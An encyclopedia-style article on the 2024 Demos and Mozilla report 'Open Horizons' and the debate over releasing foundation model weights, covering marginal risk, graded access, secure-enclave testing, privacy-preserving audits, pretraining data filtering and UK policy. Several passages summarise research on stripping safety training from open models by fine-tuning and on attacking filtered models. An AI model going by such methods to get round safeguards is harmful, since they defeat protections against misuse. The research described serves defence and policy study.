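# Open Horizons: the 2024 Demos report on degrees of openness in AI

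## The dispute over open models before the report, 2023 to mid-2024

*Open Horizons: Exploring nuanced technical and policy approaches to openness in AI* is a 2024 report by the British think tank Demos, produced with Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Elizabeth Seger led the work. The report covers foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. It looks for options between keeping a model entirely within a company and letting anyone download it, and sets out measures the UK government could take. People had been arguing since early 2023 over whether developers should publish such models at all.

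### Why the software idea fits AI badly

The word "open" came to AI from software. An open-source program has a licence that lets anyone read the source code, run it, change it and pass it on. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) dates the formal definition to 1998. Under that definition, a licence must meet ten criteria, including permission for derived works and no discrimination against any group or field of use. The best-known open-source success is the Linux kernel, which underpins operating systems that compete with Windows and MacOS.

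A program's source code is nearly everything someone needs to rebuild the program and work out why it behaves as it does, but a foundation model has no single equivalent. Its architecture is code that defines the network's structure. Training code adjusts the network on a very large body of data, which produces the weights, the numbers the model has learned. Inference code uses the weights to produce answers. A developer can publish or withhold each of these separately, along with the documentation. Anyone competent can run the model with just the architecture and weights, since inference code is easy to write. Someone with the code and data but no weights would have to pay for the training again, which in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million for a leading model.

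In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Basdevant, François and colleagues asked which parts of an AI system should count as its source code. The training data is one candidate, but developers can alter a finished model without it. The weights are another, but there is no simple way to remove one item of training data from them without retraining the whole system.

In July 2023, Meta released its language model Llama 2 as "open source". The licence restricted commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users, and it forbade anyone to train other language models on Llama 2's outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, called the label misleading. This kind of dispute is the reason for the more careful term "open-weight model", which means a model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not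 its data and code are available. Open-source AI requires more than downloadable weights, though people still dispute how much more. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sets the standard at the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires every component to be under an open licence. Seger and colleagues used "open-source" loosely in 2023, for any model with freely downloadable architecture and weights.

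Most of the dispute concerned weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers and gives customers access through an API (a controlled connection between programs) can monitor use, filter requests and cut off abusers. It loses these powers once it posts the weights for download. Seger and colleagues gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter a user could remove by deleting one line of inference code. Safety training changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, cited an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

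The developer cannot take the model back either. The weights usually fitted in a file of less than 256 gigabytes, which people could copy and share without trace. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and they leaked online about a week after it began taking requests. Developers also have difficulty getting users to install corrections. Users of ordinary software often neglect to install patches, but users of a model may have a reason to refuse a safety patch, because it often removes something the old version would do.

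Supporters of open release valued much the same independence. A researcher who has the weights can inspect and alter a model's internals, and a small company can adapt the model to its own product without asking permission.

### The GovAI paper of 2023

Positions hardened after the LLaMA leak. A Google employee warned in an internal memo, leaked in May 2023, that open models were overtaking the leading laboratories. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake", while some employees of those companies thought fully open access to the most advanced models was dangerous. In October President Biden ordered a federal study of the risks and benefits of making model weights widely available. In December more than 50 organisations led by Meta and IBM formed the AI Alliance to promote open development.

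Seger entered this dispute on the cautious side, after completing a doctorate in the philosophy of science at Cambridge in 2022 and joining the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. The GovAI paper appeared in September 2023 with more than twenty co-authors. It argues that for some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits, and that in that case developers should not open-source them, "at least not initially". It defines highly capable models as those that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It focuses on extreme risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The paper expressly does not claim that any existing model was already too risky. A footnote disclaims any prediction about the next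 generation of models, but the main text calls it prudent to assume that they could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real.

Seger and colleagues argued that the case for openness making software safer is weaker when applied to AI. They used Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's framework for judging whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. With a software flaw, attackers would probably have found it anyway, and programmers can quickly write a patch that usually closes the hole and is delivered by automatic updates. Published AI model weights, however, give attackers knowledge and abilities they would not easily have got otherwise. Developers often cannot locate the source of a bad behaviour inside the model, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some harms also call for changes in society, such as better defences against disinformation, that no patch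 can supply. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance shifts with each model, use and combination of released parts.

They then took three benefits of openness in turn and asked how much of each a developer could secure by other means.

- Outside scrutiny. Open release lets many more people look for faults, and it helps most with complex safety problems that appear only when someone alters the model. The authors proposed access for vetted auditors, professional teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses, rewards for members of the public who report failures, and staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step while watching the effects.
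- Faster progress. They thought openness did most for new applications and much less for the frontier of capability, where computing power, data and talent were the bottleneck. For safety research they favoured "research APIs", a form of structured access: chosen people can examine and fine-tune a model without receiving a copy.
- Wider control over AI. Here they were most sceptical. Open release brings more people into development, but it gives the general public little say over how companies and governments run the technology, and the original developer can fold outsiders' improvements back into its own products. They suggested citizens' assemblies, changes to company structure and regulation.

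In a November 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Seger argued that open-sourcing is one way of sharing models, that sharing models is one part of democratising development, and that development is only one of the things people might want to democratise. A democratic process might even decide against releasing a model.

The paper acknowledges that the substitutes have drawbacks. A company can pick friendly auditors, or use its control over research access to steer what researchers study. To address the second problem, the paper proposes an independent body to mediate access requests. It shows only that the alternatives could deliver part of each benefit, and in 2023 several of them, especially research APIs, barely existed.

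The paper closes with five recommendations. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to open-source at first. Before releasing a model, developers should rigorously assess its risks, including what others could turn it into by fine-tuning, and should consider less risky alternatives to open-sourcing. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work together to set detailed standards for releasing each component. Where the stakes are high enough, governments should enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines. Seger and colleagues gave no threshold at which a model becomes too risky.

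### The marginal-risk objection

Defenders of open models objected that the case for restricting them left out marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and older technologies already make possible. They argued that a model's ability to assist a criminal is not enough to justify restricting it, because the criminal may have other help. If a search engine can find the same instructions in a minute, withholding the model deprives the public of its benefits without protecting anyone.

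Researchers at Princeton and Stanford were already working on this idea in September 2023, the month of the GovAI paper. In December, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues set it out in the Stanford HAI policy brief *Considerations Governing Open Foundation Models*. They wanted policymakers to support open models for the sake of competition, innovation and the spread of power, and to fund risk monitoring and safeguards. The brief also urged policymakers to look for choke points downstream of the model, where they might stop harm more effectively, according to Basdevant and colleagues.

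A follow-up paper in February 2024 turned the idea into a six-step procedure. The analyst defines the threat precisely, assesses how large the risk is without open models, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk added by releasing weights, estimates how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper applied these steps to existing studies of open-model risk and found the evidence lacking in many cases.

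The objection applies to part of the GovAI paper. Several of its most alarming examples, such as a tester using GPT-4 to design a novel molecule and have it delivered, involved models whose weights were never public. They show what a capable model can do, but are only indirect evidence of what publishing one would add. Still, the paper did consider marginal risk, since Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor, whether an attacker could have got the knowledge anyway, is the same idea. And a finding that past releases added little risk does not refute a claim about future models. The two sides differed mainly over what to do while evidence is thin. Seger and colleagues emphasized that nobody can reverse a release, while Bommasani and colleagues emphasized the benefits lost by restricting models because of suspected risks.

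### From two camps to a range of options

In a study that same December, the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, proposed replacing the choice between open and closed with a scale. Brammer wrote the study, with contributions from Seger and others, after six months of surveys, interviews and working-group meetings. The scale adapts Irene Solaiman's earlier "gradient" of release, which runs from fully closed to fully open. Brammer's version has seven levels of access, each rated against six kinds of risk.

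| Level of access | Race to the bottom | Malicious use | Capability overhang | Compliance failure | Human out of the loop | Reinforcing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| 1. Published paper | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 2. Query API | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low | High |
| 3. Modular (research) API | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
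| 4. Download for approved or registered users | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 5. Download for anyone | High | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| 6. Fully open | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |

"Race to the bottom" means developers cutting corners to keep up with rivals, and "capability overhang" means abilities that the developer did not foresee. Between levels 3 and 4, where the model leaves the developer's servers, every rating except the one for bias goes up. Wide use spreads bias and outside inspection helps to expose it, so the ordinary query API, which has a huge number of users and allows little inspection, has the worst bias score.

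The ratings deserve some caution. Many rest on the working group's judgement, and for systems acting without human oversight, Brammer says that no known study had identified such outcomes. The race-to-the-bottom ratings are based on the assumption of a winner-takes-all market. The matrix rates only risks, while the benefits are discussed in the surrounding text. It has no column for the model's capability, so a small open model and a very powerful one would score the same. A developer cannot use it to decide whether to release a particular model. It did draw attention to intermediate degrees of openness, especially the research API, which gives outsiders more insight than ordinary access but which the developer can still withdraw.

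Mozilla sought the same middle position, but started from support for openness. In February 2024, it and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people for the Columbia Convening, many from open-source companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society. Basdevant and colleagues, including LeCun, Kapoor and the head of the Open Source Initiative, wrote up the results. They cited the GovAI paper as a case for addressing risk by restricting open models. This was a rather blunt reading, since the paper had described model sharing as valuable in most cases.

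Their contribution was to break openness down much further. They separated datasets, code and weights, each with its own sub-parts. They also separated the model from the system around it, which adds a user interface, computing infrastructure and often a filter on inputs and outputs. Licences, documentation and safeguards can attach to any of these. The distinction matters for safety because the surrounding system can sometimes distinguish a marketer asking for a persuasive email from a fraudster, which the model alone cannot do. This helps less when someone downloads the weights and builds a system without safeguards.

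The write-up lists four modest points of agreement: access to code alone does not make a model inspectable or reproducible, open models cut the costs of training and fine-tuning, foundation models need more languages and cultures, and open weights do not necessarily make a model open source. The list of disputes is much longer and includes which parts a developer must release for others to reproduce a model, whether developers should release open models in stages, how to estimate marginal risk, and how to deal with users' ability to remove the guardrails from published weights.

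Two months later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a meeting at Bellagio in Italy with a wider mix of people. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, published the outcome in July. The eighteen signatories included Seger, Solaiman and staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They declared the quarrel between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps out of date and put forward seven points of emerging consensus:

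1. Open and closed models will coexist, and both have legitimate roles, but a small subset, mostly future models, may warrant more restrictive release.
2. Openness takes many forms, and publishing weights is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for its benefits.
3. Publishing weights tends to magnify both the good and the harm a model can do.
4. Developers should decide on release by weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits.
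5. There was no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have.
6. Release decisions involve value judgements, which developers should explain and apply consistently.
7. Open models differ from open-source software.

Both sides compromised. The first point keeps the core of the GovAI paper, and for the risky cases the signatories recommended staged release and structured access, which they called "precautionary friction". In the fourth, they adopted the test that defenders of open models had demanded, and in the fifth they largely accepted the defenders' reading of the record, though they called that judgement tentative because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall impact.

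They could agree on so much partly because the statement leaves seventeen questions open, including how much difference publishing weights really makes, what form a risk threshold should take, and how to divide responsibility between companies and governments. Even marginal risk had no settled baseline. Search results are one possible baseline. If the baseline instead includes every open model already available, each new release may look harmless compared with the last one while the total risk grows.

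By the time the statement appeared, Seger had left GovAI to become director of digital policy at Demos, a cross-party think tank. The eleventh of the seventeen questions was how to expand the options for reducing risk beyond simply releasing or withholding a model. *Open Horizons* addressed that question for the British government.

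## How the report divides openness into degrees

*Open Horizons* came out of an expert workshop in June 2024, a month before the Bellagio statement appeared. Demos and Mozilla published the report in the second half of that year, and OpenUK summarized it in *State of Open The UK in 2024 Phase Four* (2024), a December survey of open technology in Britain. This account relies on the report's catalogue abstract and on summaries by OpenUK and OpenMined.

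OpenMined is a non-profit that builds tools for studying data without taking a copy. Dave Buckley of OpenMined took part in the workshop, and OpenMined's summary, also titled *Open Horizons*, concentrates on the parts of the report that feature the organisation's own work. The technical options below are therefore probably a partial list that favours OpenMined's.

### What the report set out to do

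The abstract of *Open Horizons* begins with open-source software, which has developed alongside commercial products, and often within them, for thirty years. More capable AI strained that tradition. Like the Bellagio statement, the abstract describes an "us-v.-them standoff" giving way to cooperation. The report covers where people now agree, where they still disagree, and which questions remain unanswered.

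The report examines what evidence a developer should collect before deciding whether to release a model, and how people can reduce any risks of openness. According to the abstract, it "does not pit risks against benefits", whereas the GovAI paper considered whether the risks of release outweigh the benefits. A developer still has to weigh the two eventually, but answering the report's questions can change how they compare. For example, if outsiders can examine a model properly without downloading it, the need for scrutiny is a weaker reason to publish the weights.

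### Testing a closed model inside a secure enclave

Suppose a government institute wants to test a company's unreleased model, but the company won't share the weights and the institute doesn't want to share its questions, which may be sensitive. OpenMined says the report discusses secure enclaves as a way to give outsiders structured access to closed models while protecting the company's intellectual property.

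OpenMined had proposed this to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the American study of open weights. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* reproduces part of the submission. An enclave is a chip with a built-in secret key, which in theory nobody can extract without breaking the chip. Each party encrypts its material so that only this chip can read it. The chip also encrypts its intermediate results before writing them to memory, so even the machine's administrator cannot follow the computation. In a process called attestation, the chip produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running, so each party can check that it is the program they agreed on.

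In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Each organisation put its material on its own server, along with a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote a test using the mock versions and submitted the code, with rules for what could go in and come out. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then received the real model and the real questions over an encrypted channel, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

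The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The "real" model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the "real" questions were five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that an enclave can protect a frontier model.

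Trask and colleagues name two obstacles to that. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real case. A large model also needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. Earlier enclaves on ordinary processors had suffered several kinds of attack, and the version for AI chips was still in public beta. Even with better engineering, the company will still choose whether to take part and which model to load. Attestation identifies the software that ran, but the tester still needs some reason to believe that the loaded weights are the ones the public will use.

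OpenMined's submission goes beyond testing. A company could share control of its model with a regulator and an ethics committee, and the enclave would run a job only if two of the three approved. Changing the number of voters and the threshold would produce what OpenMined, borrowing from Solaiman, calls a "gradient of openness". At the most open end, any two people in the country could approve a use. The model would then feel open to almost everyone, but a criminal would need only one accomplice to use it. The voters could still raise the threshold later, because nobody would have a copy of the model, as they would if the weights were published.

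### Outside audits and access for researchers

The report cites audits of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion as a promising example of external oversight. The audits came out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies made after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. Its members wanted to know whether recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees, were leading people to extremist material. The companies' records contained trade secrets and private information about users.

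OpenMined explains its approach in a case study for the UK government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. An auditor who takes a copy of a system has to rebuild it at some expense, and the copy may come to differ from the version in use. An auditor who works on the company's premises depends on its rules and computers, and one who uses the company's interface can ask only the questions it allows.

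The company uses PySyft, OpenMined's free software, to set up a server on its own infrastructure. As in the enclave trial, the researcher writes a program on mock data and submits it for review. The program then runs on the real records, and only the answer leaves the company. PySyft also applies differential privacy, which adds a little random noise so that an answer barely depends on whether any one person is in the data. A "privacy budget" caps how much all the answers together can reveal.

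Four outside researchers used the system before the project ended in November 2023. LinkedIn's dataset alone had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, a project that supplied some of the privacy software. The first researcher produced basic statistics for the others to build on. The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. That is a strong claim to base on four researchers and two cooperating companies. The company set the privacy budget, and when OpenMined wrote the case study, nobody could run a pilot on private data without its help. The researchers queried logs of user activity, but auditing a foundation model requires probing the model itself. The enclave trial is a closer precedent for that, though it also used PySyft.

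The report also argues for more programmes that give researchers access, and points to OpenMined's work with Reddit. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes a scheme for academics doing non-commercial work on online communities. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers beta program is growing* reports that the scheme later grew to dozens of researchers, studying topics from cross-party political conversation to the detection of AI-generated text. Researchers get material for serious study, but Reddit keeps the data and the power to set the terms, a concern the GovAI paper raised about research access to AI models. Limiting access to non-commercial academic work also excludes commercial auditors, even competent ones.

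### One model at six degrees of openness

In this invented example, a company has trained a language model that is good at biology and is considering six ways of letting people use it.

| Degree | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Who can monitor its use | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed use | Company staff | Company staff | The company | The company |
| Public interface | Anyone can test the answers; only staff see the internals | The company, and customers if it offers fine-tuning | The company, for every request | The company, for one user or for all |
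| Enclave testing | Approved testers, through agreed code, without reading the weights | Testers, only if the agreed code allows it | All parties, through the agreed code and a shared log | Any party whose approval a new test requires |
| Vetted download | Approved recipients, who have the weights | Approved recipients | Each recipient; the company relies on their reports | The company can end the licence but cannot delete the copies |
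| Open weights | Anyone, except for the training data and code | Anyone | Nobody, beyond their own machines | Nobody |
| Open weights, data and code | Anyone, including how the company trained it | Anyone, and those who can afford it can retrain it from scratch | Nobody, beyond their own machines | Nobody |

Access does not widen evenly down the table. The public interface may have millions of users and the enclave only a handful, but the enclave's testers can learn things that ordinary users can't. If the company agrees, they could fine-tune the model there to test how easily its refusals can be removed. The altered version would disappear when the enclave shut down.

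The company loses most of its control when it lets vetted users download the model's weights. From then on, it relies on a contract rather than a machine to enforce its decisions. Meta's first LLaMA model was available only as a vetted download when it leaked. Once the weights are public, the company gives up no further control over use by also publishing the data and code, but doing so lets a biologist check which papers the model learned from.

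The columns cover only what people can do with a model. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) describes openness in terms of system properties and ethical objectives as well as actions. The table also treats the company's model as the only one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. A company could keep its model in an enclave while a rival posted an equally capable one for download.

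### Keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate store

The report also discusses dividing the model with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), whereas enclaves, audits and access programmes leave it whole. In RAG, a model looks up documents in a separate store and uses them in its answer. The developer would share the base model but withhold the sensitive documents.

OpenMined's submission to the NTIA also describes a company that fears its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company keeps the model's knowledge of biology in a database and publishes everything else. The public can inspect and adapt the published model. The company can correct or withdraw any entry in the database, and could put the database in an enclave where several organisations decide who may use it.

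OpenMined's evidence was RETRO, a Google DeepMind model that performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-3 at a twenty-fifth of the size because it fetched text from a database instead of memorising it. But according to a footnote in the submission, RETRO is not RAG. RETRO learned to retrieve during training, whereas RAG adds documents to the prompt of a model that may already have learned the same material.

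Taking the biology papers out of a RAG store removes nothing from the model's weights, so a company that did this with an ordinary model would still publish the biology when it released the weights. The proposal needs a base model that never learned the sensitive material and doesn't acquire it when outsiders fine-tune the model. OpenMined acknowledged that nobody had yet built the whole system, but thought it could be ready in two to three years with enough investment.

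### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A year after the workshop, researchers at EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute tested whether such ignorance lasts (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two of 6,178 terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons. The stricter version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the main training set. A milder version passed the documents flagged in the final stage of training to a small language model, which put some back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

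O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered one 34.7% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. When the models could not see the options side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

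O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than those the team tested for comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the safeguards added after training but had no effect on the filtered models.

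O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this barrier is modest in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it could run a longer one. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, since the test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also weaker than others of the same size, and knowing the facts a multiple-choice test measures is not enough to make a weapon. Their release was very open but not completely so, since they published the models, training data and code but withheld the documents the filter had removed.

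Later work mostly strengthens the case for filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering set larger models back further than small ones, though their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by training a model against medical knowledge at intervals during its main training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring it level with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The evidence in biology itself is less clear. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning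 on those viruses improved some of its risky abilities.

All of this concerns knowledge in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested knowledge supplied in the prompt, as RAG does. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the material the filter was meant to catch, and had another model write a question on each that was hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

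Under the proposal in *Open Horizons*, an approved scientist with access to the biology store would get useful answers from a base model that knows little biology, as intended. But anyone who downloads the base model can attach their own store. O'Brien and colleagues were able to block this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. However, circuit breaking would presumably stop the approved scientist too, and it failed when they combined supplied documents with fine-tuning.

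The protection therefore depends on how hard the documents are to get. O'Brien and colleagues infer that the model would add little marginal risk if a search engine can find them, though that is less convincing for a novice who needs them explained. If the documents are scarce, withholding them does offer some protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a restricted store for closed models, where the provider can open it to trusted users and nobody else can plug in a substitute. Rathi and Radford's proposal, a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users, is also for closed models. Keeping knowledge in a separate store thus works best when the developer has not released the weights, although the idea was meant to make releasing them safer.

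## The measures proposed to the UK government and what followed

*Open Horizons* also offers the UK government ten policy options, five investments and five regulatory measures, in a list it calls non-exhaustive. When Demos published the report, the Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised an AI bill, which OpenUK expected early in 2025. OpenUK's summary mostly names the options without explaining them, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from their wording.

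| Option | Problem it would address | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| **Investments** | | |
| Funding for open-source ecosystems | Many people use shared tools, but few pay to maintain them | Public funders and the projects they support |
| National foundation models, public computing power and open data libraries | Few organisations outside large companies can afford to train leading models | Ministers, universities and public bodies with useful data |
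| Threat modelling and risk mitigation | Nobody has good evidence of which releases add danger | The AI Security Institute, security agencies and outside researchers |
| Research on the economic effects of open-sourcing models and of restricting them | Ministers cannot compare the costs of either choice | Publicly funded economists |
| Rewards for advances in AI safety and social benefit | Companies earn little from work whose benefits go to everyone | Government sets the prizes and researchers compete |
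| **Regulation** | | |
| Transparency standards for proprietary models | Outsiders cannot check the safety of closed models | Parliament or a regulator, with developers disclosing |
| Exemptions for sufficiently open and transparent models | Compliance is a heavy burden for people who give their models away | Parliament sets the criteria and a regulator applies them |
| Clearer liability | Nobody knows who pays when a published model causes harm | Parliament, then the courts |
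| Help with safety evaluation | Start-ups and open-source groups lack the means to test models | The AI Security Institute |
| Government open data policy | Developers and the public struggle to get official data | The departments that hold it |

Threat modelling and economic research would supply evidence that both sides of the marginal-risk dispute lacked. The transparency standards would require closed developers to disclose more, while the exemptions would give open developers fewer duties, so publishing a model would become less burdensome relative to keeping it secret. That could also encourage companies to publish the highly capable models that worried Seger and colleagues in 2023, unless the exemptions excluded models above some level of capability.

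### Which models are open enough for an exemption

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already contains such an exemption. The Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the same as foundation models. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use.

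The other two duties still apply to open developers because a model's weights don't reveal what it was trained on. The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, a threshold that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model passed in July 2024. The Bellagio signatories similarly thought that a small subset of models might need more caution.

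An exemption gives companies a reason to claim more openness than they offer, which critics call open-washing. Llama 2 would qualify if downloadable weights were enough, but it would fail the EU test, because the European Commission's guidance of July 2025 rules out limits based on the number of users, like the one in Meta's licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, also requires training code and detailed information about the data. Only about 20 companies and 100 individuals had registered their support for it by that December, according to OpenUK, and the Free Software Foundation was writing its own definition. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) still describes the question of what counts as open-source AI as unresolved.

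Some researchers prefer to score each part of a system. Andreas Liesenfeld of Radboud University and his co-authors used 14 dimensions covering availability, documentation and access. OpenUK (2024) reported that ChatGPT was among the least open systems, Meta's Llama models did only slightly better, Mistral's models came in the middle, and OLMo and BLOOMZ were near the top. These scores give a buyer or researcher much more information than a single label. A regulator would still have to decide what score earns an exemption, and a company could gain points for easy documentation while keeping its data secret. A rule would be harder to game if it listed the parts a developer must publish, with those parts chosen to serve the same purpose as the duty the regulator waived.

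None of these tests measures danger. *Beyond the Binary* objects to treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has shown that a release is safe, and proposes a tiered approach. Exempting an open developer from some documentation is easier to justify than exempting it from a safety test, because publication partly replaces the documentation but does not replace the test. A British exemption would also have limited reach, because British developers offering models in the EU would still have to follow EU rules.

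### Liability for what other people do with a model

According to OpenUK, *Open Horizons* warned that unclear liability rules and safety standards could stifle innovation and lead to less safe technology. Suppose a company publishes a model, a second company removes its safeguards by fine-tuning, and a customer uses the result to defraud a pensioner. The fraudster is responsible but may be untraceable or have no money, so the pensioner has good reason to sue one of the companies.

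Making the original developer pay for all later misuse would favour closed models, because a developer that has published its model's weights can no longer cut off a fraudster's access. A non-profit that gives its model away also has no sales revenue to cover damages or insurance. The safest course would often be not to publish. But if the original developer could never be liable, it would have less reason to investigate before release what others could turn the model into, as the GovAI paper recommended.

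A compromise is to judge developers on whether they took reasonable care before publishing a model, and to hold anyone who later alters it responsible for the alteration. This would need an agreed standard of testing, so clearer liability depends partly on the proposed help from the AI Security Institute. Courts would also need a way to assess marginal risk, because a developer could argue that a fraudster would have managed just as well with a rival's model.

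EU law offers a partial precedent. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. The exemption protects volunteers, but it is less clear how the directive applies to a company like Meta, which gives models away for commercial reasons, or whether a model counts as defective when it follows a fraudster's instructions.

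### The Open Dividend, 2025

Demos published a sequel in July 2025, *The Open Dividend: Building an AI openness strategy to unlock the UK's AI potential*, again with Mozilla's support. Its central recommendation is that the UK should have a strategy for openness in AI. According to Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025), Demos argued that the UK cannot outspend the United States or China but can "out-collaborate" them, and that it should make models, datasets, computing power and safety tools more openly accessible. Demos expected this to encourage innovation, make AI cheaper to adopt and safer to develop, and reduce dependence on a few foreign companies.

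*Open Horizons* was about evidence and risk, but a year later *The Open Dividend* mainly argued for openness as economic policy. Mozilla describes safety as one of the benefits of openness. The resources that *The Open Dividend* proposes opening up resemble those in the investment half of the 2024 proposals.

Mozilla supports the economic argument with a McKinsey survey of more than 700 businesses. Half of the respondents already used open-source tools across their AI systems, and organisations that saw AI as vital to their competitive future were over 40% more likely than the rest to use open-source models and tools. This is evidence that companies like open tools, but not that a country grows faster by publishing its own. British companies can download American and Chinese models whatever their government does. Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK and a strong supporter of openness, pointed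 out in OpenUK's July 2026 report that a country that open-sources its innovations makes them available to its competitors too.

The argument about dependence looked stronger after June 2026, when American export controls cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who maintains widely used open-source software, told OpenUK that he could no longer scan it for security flaws and had to wait for others to report them. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. But the replacement, the Chinese model DeepSeek, was expensive to run, and he agreed that in the long term it swapped one dependency for another. He thought the answer was national models built on open training data.

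### What the government did in 2025 and 2026

The government's first big statement on AI, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, said the UK should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and called for national champions. OpenUK complained that open source was "glaringly missing". In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the government's sovereign AI unit would support open-source AI as a cheaper way to gain independence. The minister, Lord Vallance, began his reply by agreeing about the value of openness (Hansard, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025). In November, *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, urged the government to connect open-source models with public computing power and get institutions to use them.

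In June 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced support specifically for open-source developers, including an Open-Source AI Builder Fund for the best projects from a government hackathon, mentoring from the government's in-house AI team, and a board of ten developers under 30 to advise ministers. The fund provides 160,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, which the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) values at just over £500,000. One winning project identifies hospital patients who have been overlooked while waiting for treatment and drafts letters to them. This support is the closest the government has come to the menu's funding for open-source ecosystems. It also resembles the proposed rewards for social benefit, though not those for safety.

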